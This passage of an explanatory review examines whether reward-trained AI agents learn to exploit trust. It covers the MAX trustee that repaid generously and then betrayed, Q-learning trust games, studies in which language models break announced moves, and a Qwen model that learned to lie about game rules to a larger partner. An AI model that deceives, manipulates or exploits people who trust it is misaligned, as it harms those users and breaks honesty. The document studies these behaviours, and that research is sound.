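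The evidence for the strong form is mixed. People typically invest about half of what they have in the trust game, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). At that rate, MAX's partners would have ended with 127 units, a heavy loss. But that average describes people in general, and MAX's early repayments encouraged its partners to invest more. Zhang and colleagues write that people kept their investments high despite receiving low repayments, which doesn't settle whether they lost units. With the agent's total fixed at 273, average investments of 15 would mean that it repaid 39% overall and people made a small profit, whereas a repayment share of a quarter would mean investments of about 12 and a loss of about 30 units.

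The published numbers are not enough to settle the question. Dezfouli and colleagues deposited anonymised data on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. An analysis of each person's total would be more useful than the average, because many people could have lost money even if the average was slightly above 200. Those who lost might share some habit, such as forgiving quickly.

MAX's 273 units are also fewer than the 300 that a fair trustee earns with fully trusting partners. MAX may still have played well, because real investors might not have trusted a fair trustee so completely. But the shortfall suggests that part of what people lost to MAX never reached the agent, since the units they held back didn't triple.

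### What did the investors think they were playing against?

Dezfouli and colleagues don't report what they told the investors about the trustee. The CSIRO press release describes the experiments as games "against a computer", but this doesn't show what participants believed at the time.

Other studies with the same kind of game are clearer about this. In *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, which also used ten rounds, the researchers led participants to believe that the trustee was an anonymous peer at another site who would be paid according to his or her winnings. In *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences*, the researchers wanted to avoid deceiving participants, so they told them they were playing with an avatar.

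The belief could have affected the results in either direction. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which investors trusted in 63% of trials when a computer made the trustee's decision, and in 49% when a person had made it. A real person received the trustee's earnings in both cases, so generosity towards that person can't explain the difference. The likely explanation is that people dislike being betrayed by another person more than losing to a random process. The effect came mainly from men, though, and Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also cite contrary evidence.

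More recent findings about AI point the other way. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports a study in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI program was making decisions for their partner. When they weren't sure whether a program was involved, they behaved normally.

If MAX's investors thought they were playing a person, the results may overstate how much people would entrust to a system they knew was an AI. If they knew it was a computer, they may not have expected it to have a motive or suspected that someone had trained it to profit from them. A user of a commercial assistant could easily be just as unsuspecting. Testing how these beliefs affect trust would require telling different groups different things about the same agent, including what its reward was.

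### How much depends on the model of people?

MAX learned from a simulated investor, so its strategy could only be as good as the simulation. The simulation was trained on 232 games in which people played against random repayments. MAX repaid generously at first and then little, a pattern that is rare in random play. For example, a random trustee repays at least 75% in each of the first two rounds and then nothing for three rounds in about one game in 780, so the training games probably didn't include one. The simulated investor had to extrapolate from other games when it encountered such a sequence.

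Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they used a small network partly to limit it. They suggest that the agents may have done slightly worse against people than in simulation partly because the groups recruited for training and testing differed. People may also have reacted more strongly to betrayal than the simulation predicted. Either way, the loss was small, and a better model of investors would presumably have made MAX more profitable.

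The other two experiments in the article show that agents of this kind depend heavily on whom they trained against. In one of them, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and sometimes received a reward. The agent had to make exactly 25 rewards available on each square, but it could decide when, and it aimed to make people prefer one of the squares. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time. The agent achieved this mainly by placing rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it.

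Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent for this task against an artificial learner that followed a simple mathematical rule. That agent got the artificial learner to choose the target square about 73% of the time, but the simulated humans only 58% of the time. The agent trained on simulated humans reached only 55% against the artificial learner. The researchers didn't run the same check in the trust game, so we shouldn't assume that MAX's strategy works on everyone. It might fail against people who are used to bargaining or have read about it.

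In the remaining experiment, participants had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The agent chose the order of the symbols without any information about how each participant was doing. The 139 people it played against made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but it shows that an agent can exploit a general human weakness, here lapses of attention, without tracking individuals.

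Dezfouli and colleagues say that one advantage of their method is that it works wherever enough ordinary behavioural data already exist. This is probably the part of the experiment most relevant to real users. A company that has recorded how millions of customers respond to offers, refunds and disappointments has much better data for modelling them than the experiment's 232 ten-round games.

### What else limits the result

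The stakes were very low. Participants received $0.40 for taking part and one cent for each unit they earned. A participant who never invested would have earned $2.00 on top of the fee. Someone who ended with 127 units, as in the second row of the table, would have lost 73 cents by trusting MAX. People might be more careful with a month's salary, or give up on a bad partner much sooner. Participants might also have invested partly out of curiosity about what the trustee would do.

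The agent was also restricted by having only five possible repayments. MAX couldn't return just over a third, the least it could repay to keep an investor who only wants to avoid a loss. With finer choices, an agent could have offered 35% every round, which would look less like swindling than what MAX did. It could also have earned at least as much from the simulated investor, because MAX's strategy would still have been available to it.

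As in any basic trust game, investors saw every repayment and MAX couldn't talk to them, which made exploitation harder than it might be elsewhere. But participants couldn't switch to another trustee or warn other investors. MAX's reward was exactly the money it kept from the other player, which isn't necessarily true of a commercial assistant. Dezfouli, quoted by CSIRO, called the research "theoretical", though with "potentially quite staggering" implications.

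### Has anyone repeated it?

No later experiment appears to have trained a trustee to maximise its own earnings and then had it play against people. The finding about human investors therefore depends on one experiment with 209 people and one trained agent.

Later work has used other parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues kept the trust game but replaced the human investors with language models, and took their human results from the original experiment. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied how trained agents steer human choices and how an auditor might detect this steering, but it covered the two squares and the key-pressing task, not the trust game.

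Researchers have also had people play against selfish trustees that follow a script. In the study with the avatar, the game lasted 15 rounds. The trustee was equally trustworthy in both conditions for the first five rounds, then became untrustworthy in one condition. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, a selfish trustee first returned the full investment and later returned between half and all of it, so the investor never made a profit. These experiments can show how people respond to betrayal, but not whether reward training leads to it, because the researchers scripted the betrayal. Nobody specified that MAX should be generous first and selfish later. It learned to play in that order because doing so brought the most reward.

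The closest later experiment with a learning agent is *Learning to Lie*, in which three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team. The people didn't know that the assistant was working against them. It used a model of how their trust in it changed to influence the group's decisions, and it harmed the team's results whether that model was based on earlier literature or learned from data. This supports the idea that a model of people's trust is enough to mislead them, in a setting where the agent gives advice instead of handing back money. But the researchers had given the assistant the goal of harming the team, whereas the losses of MAX's investors were a side effect of training it to earn.

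## Does the outcome change when the trusting side is a learning agent too?

MAX learned to play against a simulated investor with fixed habits, which began each game as trusting as the last, however often MAX had cheated it. A real investor may learn from such losses and stop sending money, leaving the trustee with no earnings. In some simulations where both sides learn by trial and error, this threat is enough to make a purely self-interested trustee repay. These results are the strongest support for the claim that reward maximisation can produce trustworthiness, but most of the conditions behind them don't hold for AI products and their users.

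### How a Q-learner updates its estimates

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, the simpler method behind MAX's deep Q-learning. Instead of a neural network, the agent keeps a table with its reward estimate, Q(s, a), for every action a that it can take in every state s. After each action, the agent updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [reward + γ · highest Q in the next state].

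The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the latest experience shifts the estimate. At α = 0.1 the old estimate keeps 90% of its weight, and at α = 0.9 it keeps 10%. As before, γ is the discount factor, and the agent occasionally tries a random action.

Suppose a trustee holds 3 units and can repay half or nothing, and it currently estimates the value of each action at 5. If it repays half, the investor will still trust it, and its best estimate in the next state is 5. If it keeps everything, the investor won't trust it, and its best estimate in the next state is 2. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, repaying raises that action's estimate to 4.5 + 0.1 × (1.5 + 4.5) = 5.1, while keeping everything lowers that action's estimate to 4.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 1.8) = 4.98. With γ = 0.1, the estimates become 4.7 for repaying and 4.82 for keeping everything, so the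 agent learns to keep everything.

### How two learners came to trust each other

Zheng and colleagues applied this method to a trust game in which the investor has 1 unit and either sends it or keeps it. If the investor sends it, the amount is tripled, and the trustee either repays half or keeps everything.

| | Trustee repays half | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Investor sends 1 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 3 |
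| Investor keeps 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

*Earnings per round, investor / trustee.*

The two agents swap roles every round. Each has one Q-table for investing and another for repaying, and the state is what both players chose in the previous round. The simulations ran for 100 million rounds.

Trust and repayment became common only with a small α and a large γ. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example, agents both trusted and repaid more than 60% of the time. With other values, the agents mostly refused to invest, and trustees then chose repayment and betrayal about equally often, since no money depended on the choice.

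In the successful runs, trust fell before it rose. At first, betrayal earned trustees more than repayment did, and investors lost money on average and began to hold back. After about 100 rounds, investors were sending so little that betrayal no longer had an advantage. Trustees began to favour repayment, investors began sending more after a delay, and each change made the other more profitable. Eventually the trustee repaid in every state, while the investor sent money after a repayment and refused after a betrayal. The investor learned to punish betrayal, without being programmed to, because doing so brought it more reward.

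This process fails when α = 0.9, because each new experience almost erases what the investor learned before, and when γ = 0.1, because the trustee gives too little weight to the investments it will lose. More random actions also reduce trust.

Zheng and colleagues then varied the multiplier and the share that a repaying trustee returned. Trust appeared once that share reached roughly the break-even share, and it disappeared above about 0.8. Zheng and colleagues interpret the upper limit as a desire for fairness, but the agents are rewarded only for their own earnings, and self-interest may be enough to explain it. A trustee whose next turn comes two rounds later multiplies its value by 0.9² = 0.81, so the condition derived earlier for a game with no fixed end would allow shares up to 0.81.

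The lower limit matters more for exploitation. The simulated investors learned to refuse terms that lost them money, but they accepted terms that left them only slightly better off. Learning protected them from the strong form of exploitation but not the weak one. The simulation also can't show how far a trustee would push its repayments down, because the researchers fixed the share and the trustee could only choose whether to pay it.

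Two features of the design made trust easier to reach. The agents didn't know the round number, so they couldn't learn to betray in the last round as MAX did. The trustee also chose between repayment and betrayal even when the investor had sent nothing, and the investor could see that choice, so a trustee could restore its reputation without giving anything up.

A trustee that planned ahead could take advantage of this. Suppose the roles were permanent and the investor followed the rule it had learned. The trustee could keep all 3 units in one round, choose "repay" in the next, when it had received nothing, and then betray the returning investor again. Over two rounds it would earn 3 units, the same as by always repaying, but sooner. The investor would earn 1 unit, compared with 3 if the trustee always repaid and 2 if the investor never invested.

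### What alternating the roles does

When two agents swap roles and behave alike, they earn equal amounts even if they betray each other. If both always invest and always repay half, each earns 1.5 as investor and 1.5 as trustee, a total of 3 over two rounds. If both always invest and never repay, each earns 0 as investor and 3 as trustee, which is the same total. If the roles were permanent, never repaying would leave the investor with nothing and the trustee with everything. Swapping roles also lets the victim retaliate directly, because the betrayer depends on the victim's repayment in the next round.

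Zheng and colleagues got the same results when they assigned roles at random each round, but they report no simulation with permanent roles. In theory, a permanent trustee could still repay if it values the future enough. Some indirect evidence for this comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that Q-learners in this game arrived at fair offers whether their roles rotated, changed at random or stayed fixed. However, a responder can punish a low offer immediately by rejecting it, whereas an investor has already handed over the money.

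The closest test with permanent roles gave a much less encouraging result. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 investors and 120 trustees, all Q-learners with α = 0.1. Each round matched every investor with a random trustee, so an investor met any given trustee about once in 120 rounds. In the setting they studied most closely, betrayal earned the trustee about 21% more than repaying, compared with twice as much in the two-player game. Trustees received a small bonus for a better reputation.

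Still, on average, no more than 21% of interactions ended in an investment that the trustee honoured, even when the multiplier was close to 6. Trustees honoured about half of the investments they received, roughly what random choice would produce. Investors barely reacted to the previous round's outcome. At a high multiplier, those who weighed gains and losses equally invested 33% of the time after a betrayal and 31% after a repayment. An investor who will probably face a different trustee next has little reason to react, and if investors don't react, trustees have little incentive to repay.

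Most of the investing came from agents that the researchers had designed to count losses at half their real size. When trustees honour half of all investments, an investor in this model breaks even at a multiplier of 4, but these agents would count investing as worthwhile from a multiplier of about 3. Between those two multipliers, they would lose money on average.

Permanent roles may not be the only reason this result differs from Zheng and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues also paired agents at random, had them act at random five times as often, and ran most simulations for only 12,000 rounds. When they extended the simulation to 36,000 rounds, trust kept falling in two of the three settings they tested and recovered late in the third.

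### A learning investor and a trustee that follows a fixed rule

In Nobandegani and colleagues' simulations, only the investor learns. It chooses what fraction of its money to send, in steps of a tenth. The researchers set by hand the probability that the trustee returns anything and the share it returns when it does. The simulations can therefore show when an investor learns that investing is profitable, but not what would lead a trustee to repay.

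The investor already knows how much a repaying trustee returns, but has to learn how often that happens. For each amount it can invest, it counts how often it got something back and how often it got nothing. Before each investment, it uses these counts to draw a plausible repayment probability for each amount, then picks the amount with the highest estimated earnings. With this method, called Thompson sampling, the draws vary more for uncertain options, so the investor sometimes tries them.

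Over 20,000 trials, the investors learned to follow the all-or-nothing rule described earlier. They ended up sending nothing to a trustee that returned half of the tripled amount half the time, and everything to a second trustee that returned the whole tripled amount half the time.

In some versions, larger investments made the trustee both more generous and more likely to repay. If the share and the probability both grow in proportion to the investment, the second trustee returns 1.5 × f² for each unit sent, where f is the fraction invested. Sending half then brings back only 0.375 per unit, and the only available amounts that make a profit are nine tenths and everything. An investor who tried only small amounts would wrongly conclude that this trustee wasn't worth trusting. The same investor would wrongly conclude that MAX was worth trusting, because MAX repaid small early investments generously.

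This investor weighs all past outcomes equally, so a planning opponent can exploit its long memory. Suppose a trustee returns half of the full, tripled investment 1,000 times and then keeps everything. The investor goes on sending money until the trustee has repaid it in fewer than two thirds of all rounds. That takes about 500 more rounds, by which time the investor has lost everything it gained in the first 1,000.

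### When one side learns better than the other

The two agents in Zheng and colleagues' game use the same method with the same settings, so neither can outwit the other for long. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (2024) studies games in which one player knows how the other learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that planned its moves around an ordinary Q-learner's updates earned an average value of 0.2051, compared with 0.1041 when both players were Q-learners. But the Q-learner benefited when two planners competed over it, which suggests that a choice of providers could help users.

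A difference in learning speed can reduce cooperation even without deliberate manipulation. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies agents that learn by a different method, updating their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. The two agents generally cooperated most when their learning rates were similar and less as the rates diverged, though the full pattern was more complicated. Neither study used a trust game, in which the investor is more exposed because it has to move first.

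### Neighbours, reputation and social norms

Trust between learners can also arise in larger groups if the same partners keep meeting. Zheng and colleagues placed 50 agents in a line, each playing only with its two nearest neighbours, and trust with repayment settled at around 70%. This required a higher discount factor and less random action than the two-player game. Each agent learned separately how to treat each neighbour, so trust in one didn't extend to the other.

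Arranging players in space has much less effect when they learn by imitation. In *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020), Kumar, Capraro and Perc had players copy successful strategies on a grid and found almost the same results as in a population where anyone could meet anyone. This suggests that the Q-learners benefited from their separate history with each neighbour, rather than from the spatial arrangement alone.

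The *Brief review* describes later work that adds reputation. Zhu, Xing and Xia combined Q-learning on a grid with second-order social norms, which judge an action partly by the reputation of the person it affects. They found that group wealth could improve even when the temptation to betray was strong. Another study found that reputation significantly increased trust and wealth in networks where agents interact in groups.

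How a model includes reputation affects what its results show. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* that most models either use reputation to change the agents' payoffs or include it in the state the agents observe. If reputation is only part of the state, a trustee still maximises its own earnings, and it behaves well because others may otherwise refuse to deal with it. If a good reputation brings extra reward, as in Ren, Yao and colleagues' *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent has a different objective, so its cooperation is not evidence about agents rewarded only for their own earnings.

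### Which of these conditions hold for a deployed system?

The user always relies on the assistant. They never switch roles, so the assistant never depends on the user to reciprocate.

Users often return to the same product, so they keep dealing with the same partner. But each user is one of perhaps millions, so the system loses very little when one leaves. In the two-player simulation, the trustee loses all its income when the investor walks away. Many users would have to notice the same bad behaviour and leave to put similar pressure on the system.

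Users are also unlikely to adapt as fast as the system, or to get enough chances to adapt at all. The simulated investors lost money for about 100 rounds before trust began to recover, and behaviour became fully stable only after about a million, whereas a person choosing washing machines gets only a handful of attempts.

The trustee also has to be able to learn from the investor's refusals. In the simulations, it updates its estimates after every round. A deployed model typically stays the same until its developer trains it again, so it learns nothing in the meantime from a user who leaves in protest. The next version learns from the departure only if the training data and reward reflect it.

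*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a situation closer to that of real users, in which a user and a developer interact repeatedly in permanent roles. The developer can save money by supplying an unsafe system, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Most of the analysis assumes that people copy strategies that have worked for others. In one ten-round example, a developer earns 3.5 per round from a safe system that the user adopts. An unsafe system earns 3.9 per round if the user never checks, but an average of only 0.39 if the user checks every time and leaves after the first bad result.

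Vigilant users thus make safety profitable. But once developers are reliably safe, users gain nothing by checking, and those who stop make unsafe systems profitable again. When checking cost little, the simulated developers settled on safe systems, but at a higher cost both sides repeatedly cycled between good behaviour and relapse. Penalties larger than the cost of safety can keep developers safe even if users never check. Without such penalties, if users are still somewhat better off with an unsafe system than with none, the stable outcome is that everyone adopts it and developers keep it unsafe, which is the weak form of exploitation.

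## Do language models share what is entrusted to them, and what does reward training change?

The learning agents in those simulations started with no habits, so reward shaped everything they did later. A language model has already learned from human writing before anyone rewards it for its own gain. It might therefore return what people entrust to it because humans often do the same. Several studies test how released models behave in games of this kind. One also rewards models for their own earnings during training, which shows whether the cooperative habits last.

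### What repayment do models expect?

Yan and colleagues had 20 language models make a chain of predictions about the trust game. At each step, the model saw five past transactions, in which investors had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. It then predicted what fraction of the tripled money a trustee would return next. A program generated five new transactions in which trustees returned roughly that fraction, and put them into a fresh prompt with the same question.

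Each step replaces the evidence but not the model's expectations, so the influence of the starting share fades and the chain settles on the model's expected share. Suppose a model's expectations match the behaviour of human trustees, with an average share of 0.372 and the usual spread. In the statistical model that Yan and colleagues use, these expectations carry as much weight as 17 observed dollars, against the 75 dollars in the five transactions. Each step then closes 17/92, or about 18%, of the remaining distance to 0.372. A chain that starts at 0.9 drops to about 0.80 after one step and is within 0.01 of 0.372 after twenty. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each model from nine starting shares, and the chains typically settled within 20 steps.

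GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution of repayments. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower repayments than people make on average. Yan and colleagues show these results only as curves, so it isn't clear whether the predicted repayments fall below the break-even share. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks instead of one.

Under the main prompt, the model imagines being a behavioural economics researcher and predicts how much "player B" will return, so these are predictions about somebody else. A model could predict that people will return little and still be generous itself, or predict that they will return a lot and keep the money itself.

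Yan and colleagues therefore also put GPT-4.1 in the trustee's position. It saw one past transaction and an investment of up to $8, then chose how much to repay. They predicted these choices by combining the past transaction with different starting expectations. The typical error was 0.119 with GPT-4.1's own expectations from the chains, 0.127 with the human distribution, and 0.161 with every share treated as equally likely.

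This is some evidence that GPT-4.1's predictions reflect its own behaviour, but the check is weak. Treating every share as equally likely gives a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4.1's choices, and using the model's own expectations raises this only to 0.82. Most of the agreement must therefore come from its reaction to the transaction it has just seen. The error of 0.119 is also three times the gap between the human average and the break-even share. Yan and colleagues report the check only for GPT-4.1, so GPT-5.2's low predictions might reflect a cynical view of people rather than a tendency to keep more itself.

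GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on who the investor was. Its average predicted share varied between 0.298 and 0.447 for investors ranging from doctors to famous businessmen. Yan and colleagues also described investors as high or low in warmth and competence. For an investor low in both, GPT-4.1 predicted a share of 0.18, a heavy loss. High competence alone raised the prediction to only 0.20, while high warmth alone raised it to about 0.35, just above break-even. If a model's own repayments followed the same pattern, the losses from trusting it would depend on how warm the user seemed.

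A more direct test is to ask the model for its own decision. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks for AI models, makes the model a banker who holds $150 after an investment of $50 and asks how much it would return. However, the prompt states that each player's goal is to earn more, so a model that returned little might just be following instructions.

### Do models keep their word?

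An assistant can make promises, unlike the trustee in the basic trust game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move.

When all five agents ran on the same model, the proportion of announcements they broke ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in another. The game mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the "diner's dilemma", where a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each person is tempted to order an expensive meal. It broke only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. In the cases where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in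 the private plan, although Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produced the decision.

Agents can break their announcements without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents mostly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each per round, while the GPT agents all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

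Exploitation appeared when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. If all five had ordered the expensive meal, each would have earned 2.00, so Llama did far worse by trusting the announcements than by ignoring them. The gap persisted over all ten rounds, even though Llama could see what the others had done.

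The prompts encouraged this behaviour by telling every agent to maximise its own outcome and asking it to plan its announcement separately from its move. The results show that current models readily deceive others under such instructions, but a user who asks an assistant for advice hasn't told it to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

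### Do reasoning models share less?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. If reasoning models turned out to be more selfish than other language models, reward training would be an obvious possible cause.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four developers' models with and without explicit reasoning. In their dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who then receives 200. In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A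 contributor therefore gets back only 50 of its own 100 points.

| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
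| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison. The dictator game is the closest to a trustee's choice because the other player cannot respond to the decision, although nobody has entrusted the points to the model. The reasoning models also gave away less in this game, but the decreases were much smaller than the drop from 96% to 20% in the public goods game.

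Li and Shirado also had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play the public goods game for ten rounds. In these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less while benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. But groups of four o1 agents earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer public goods game, in which seven agents could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. The models without explicit reasoning contributed on average between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens per round. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and it gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. The prompts didn't give the agents a goal, unlike those in the study by Shi and colleagues, so o1-mini free-rode without being told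 to maximise its earnings.

However, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

Neither study isolates reward training as the cause. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared different released models, which may differ in size, data and much else. Li and Shirado say they assume the models in each pair share their training data and algorithms. Their clearest comparison is Claude, because the same model answered with extended thinking off and on, but this measures the effect of reasoning while answering, not of training. The effect of reasoning was small in the two cooperation games and somewhat larger in the dictator game.

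Li and Shirado also found evidence that cooperation can drop without reward training. They asked GPT-4o, with no further training, to reason in steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. In one example, the last step the model listed was to ensure its self-interest. So a model may work out the selfish answer when it has room to think. Reward training could still make such reasoning more common.

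### At which stage of training does cooperation fall?

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, come closer to separating the effects of the training stages. They compared three saved versions from each of seven families of open models. The base model had only learned to continue text, the second had also learned to imitate example answers, and the final one had received further training on preferences or rewards. Each version played seven social dilemmas against copies of itself for 200 rounds. In these games, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all players do so.

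In one game, each of three players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. When the benefit was largest, base models cooperated 54% of the time, versions trained on example answers 16%, and final versions 12%, so almost all of the drop came before the preference or reward training. Both later versions also cooperated less than the base models in a trust game with one investor and two trustees, but that measure combines the investor's decisions with the trustees'.

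The base models' cooperation hardly changed when the benefit became smaller, which suggests that many of their choices were close to random. Some of the fall in cooperation may therefore be only because the later versions understood the game better. The last stage of training also rewarded things like answers people preferred, not points won in a game. *Coopshift* shows that cooperation can fall without reward training, but it doesn't show what happens when a model's reward is its own earnings.

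Agents also cooperated less when they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two. Cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 in the final versions. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in four games, including a trust game, and finds it weaker when models don't reason explicitly. The decline is unexpected, because a longer record of a partner's behaviour ought to make reciprocity easier.

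### A game in which both sides must trust

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this question directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models in three games, rewarding each model for its own points. The most relevant game is Trust-and-Split.

Two players share ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they share the coins in proportion to their proposals. The game then reveals both hands and both proposals, so each player can see whether the other lied.

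Two players do best by telling the truth and giving all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. That player earns 100 points and the other nothing, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

The player with the losing hand is in much the same position as an investor. By asking for nothing, it gives up five coins worth only 5 points to it, and the other player gains 50. It is repaid in a later round, when the hands are reversed and the partner gives up its own coins. As in the simulations with alternating roles, each player sometimes has to trust and sometimes has the chance to betray.

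### Training on their own points made the models greedy

In the first experiment, each model played against itself and was rewarded only for its own points. The training algorithm ran several games with the same sequence of hands. If the points that followed a move were above the average for the other games, the move had a positive "advantage", and the algorithm made the model more likely to choose it.

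Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all became greedy in all three games. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, every model started by earning more than greedy players do, but lost this lead during training. In Trust-and-Split and a similar game without messages, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started badly and became greedy straight away. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told each other the truth about their hands, but then asked for all ten coins.

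Trust-and-Split used a discount factor of 0.96, which weights future rewards heavily enough that a reward-maximising agent would give up a few points to keep a reciprocating partner. A known last round probably wasn't responsible either, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length.

This probably happened because generosity earns more only against a partner who responds to it. Early in training, neither copy reliably punished greed, so asking for more coins brought more reward and both became greedier. Once both were greedy, a generous proposal lost coins. The Q-learners described earlier escaped from a similar low point because investors stopped sending money, which left nothing to gain from betrayal. But in Trust-and-Split, asking for all ten coins always brings at least five, so greed always has an immediate advantage.

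To test whether the reward was responsible, Piche and colleagues kept the algorithm but rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' points. These agents learned to earn 49.9 points each per round, out of a maximum of 50, while the agents trained on their own points earned 27.5. Like the comparison of MAX and FAIR, this is clear evidence that the reward caused the difference.

But the agents trained on the sum couldn't protect themselves. When Piche and colleagues paired them with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 points to the greedy agents' 50.6. They would have earned 27.5 by always asking for all ten coins, so this is exploitation in the strong form. A truthful partner who asked for all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would have earned 25, so the agents must also have given up coins that were worth more to them than to the other player.

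### Learning to lie to a larger model

Piche and colleagues then trained a small, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding it for its own points against a much larger partner that couldn't learn. The partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at a low reasoning setting. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to score more points than its partner, and the gap kept widening.

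The small model did this partly by misstating the rules. In some cases, GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the small model held scissors. The small model claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one example that Piche and colleagues examined, it had reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the other player might be deceiving it. The same training also succeeded against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, though Piche and colleagues could afford only one run.

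The small model learned to lie without being told to, because its reward counted points and false claims earned points when its partner believed them. When the models trained against copies of themselves, they stayed honest about their hands, probably because their partner asked for all ten coins regardless, so lying gained them nothing. Whether reward training leads to deception therefore seems to depend on how gullible the training partner is, which is worrying for a system that learns from people who trust it.

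### How Advantage Alignment works

Agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards are easy to exploit, while agents trained on their own reward learn to exploit others. Piche and colleagues tried to avoid both outcomes with Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier helped develop for small neural networks.

Call the agent's own advantage in round t A₁(t) and the other player's A₂(t). Ordinary training strengthens or weakens each move in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

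A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + γ³A₁(t−3) + …]

- A₁(t) is the ordinary term. It favours moves that are good for the agent itself.
- A₂(t) is positive if the move was better than usual for the other player and negative if it was worse.
- The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, and the discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight.
- β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, the method is ordinary training on the agent's own reward.

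If the agent has lately done well, the sum in brackets is positive, and the added term reinforces moves that help the other player. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative, and the term reinforces moves that hurt the other player.

For example, the Trust-and-Split settings are β = 2 and γ = 0.96. Suppose giving up coins has an advantage of −0.1 for the agent and +0.5 for the other player, while taking them has the opposite values. If the agent's advantage was +0.2 in the last round and +0.1 in the round before, the sum in brackets is 0.96 × 0.2 + 0.96² × 0.1, or about 0.28. The added term for giving up coins is then 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.28, or about 0.27. If the agent's advantages in those two rounds were −0.2 and −0.1 instead, the term is about −0.27.

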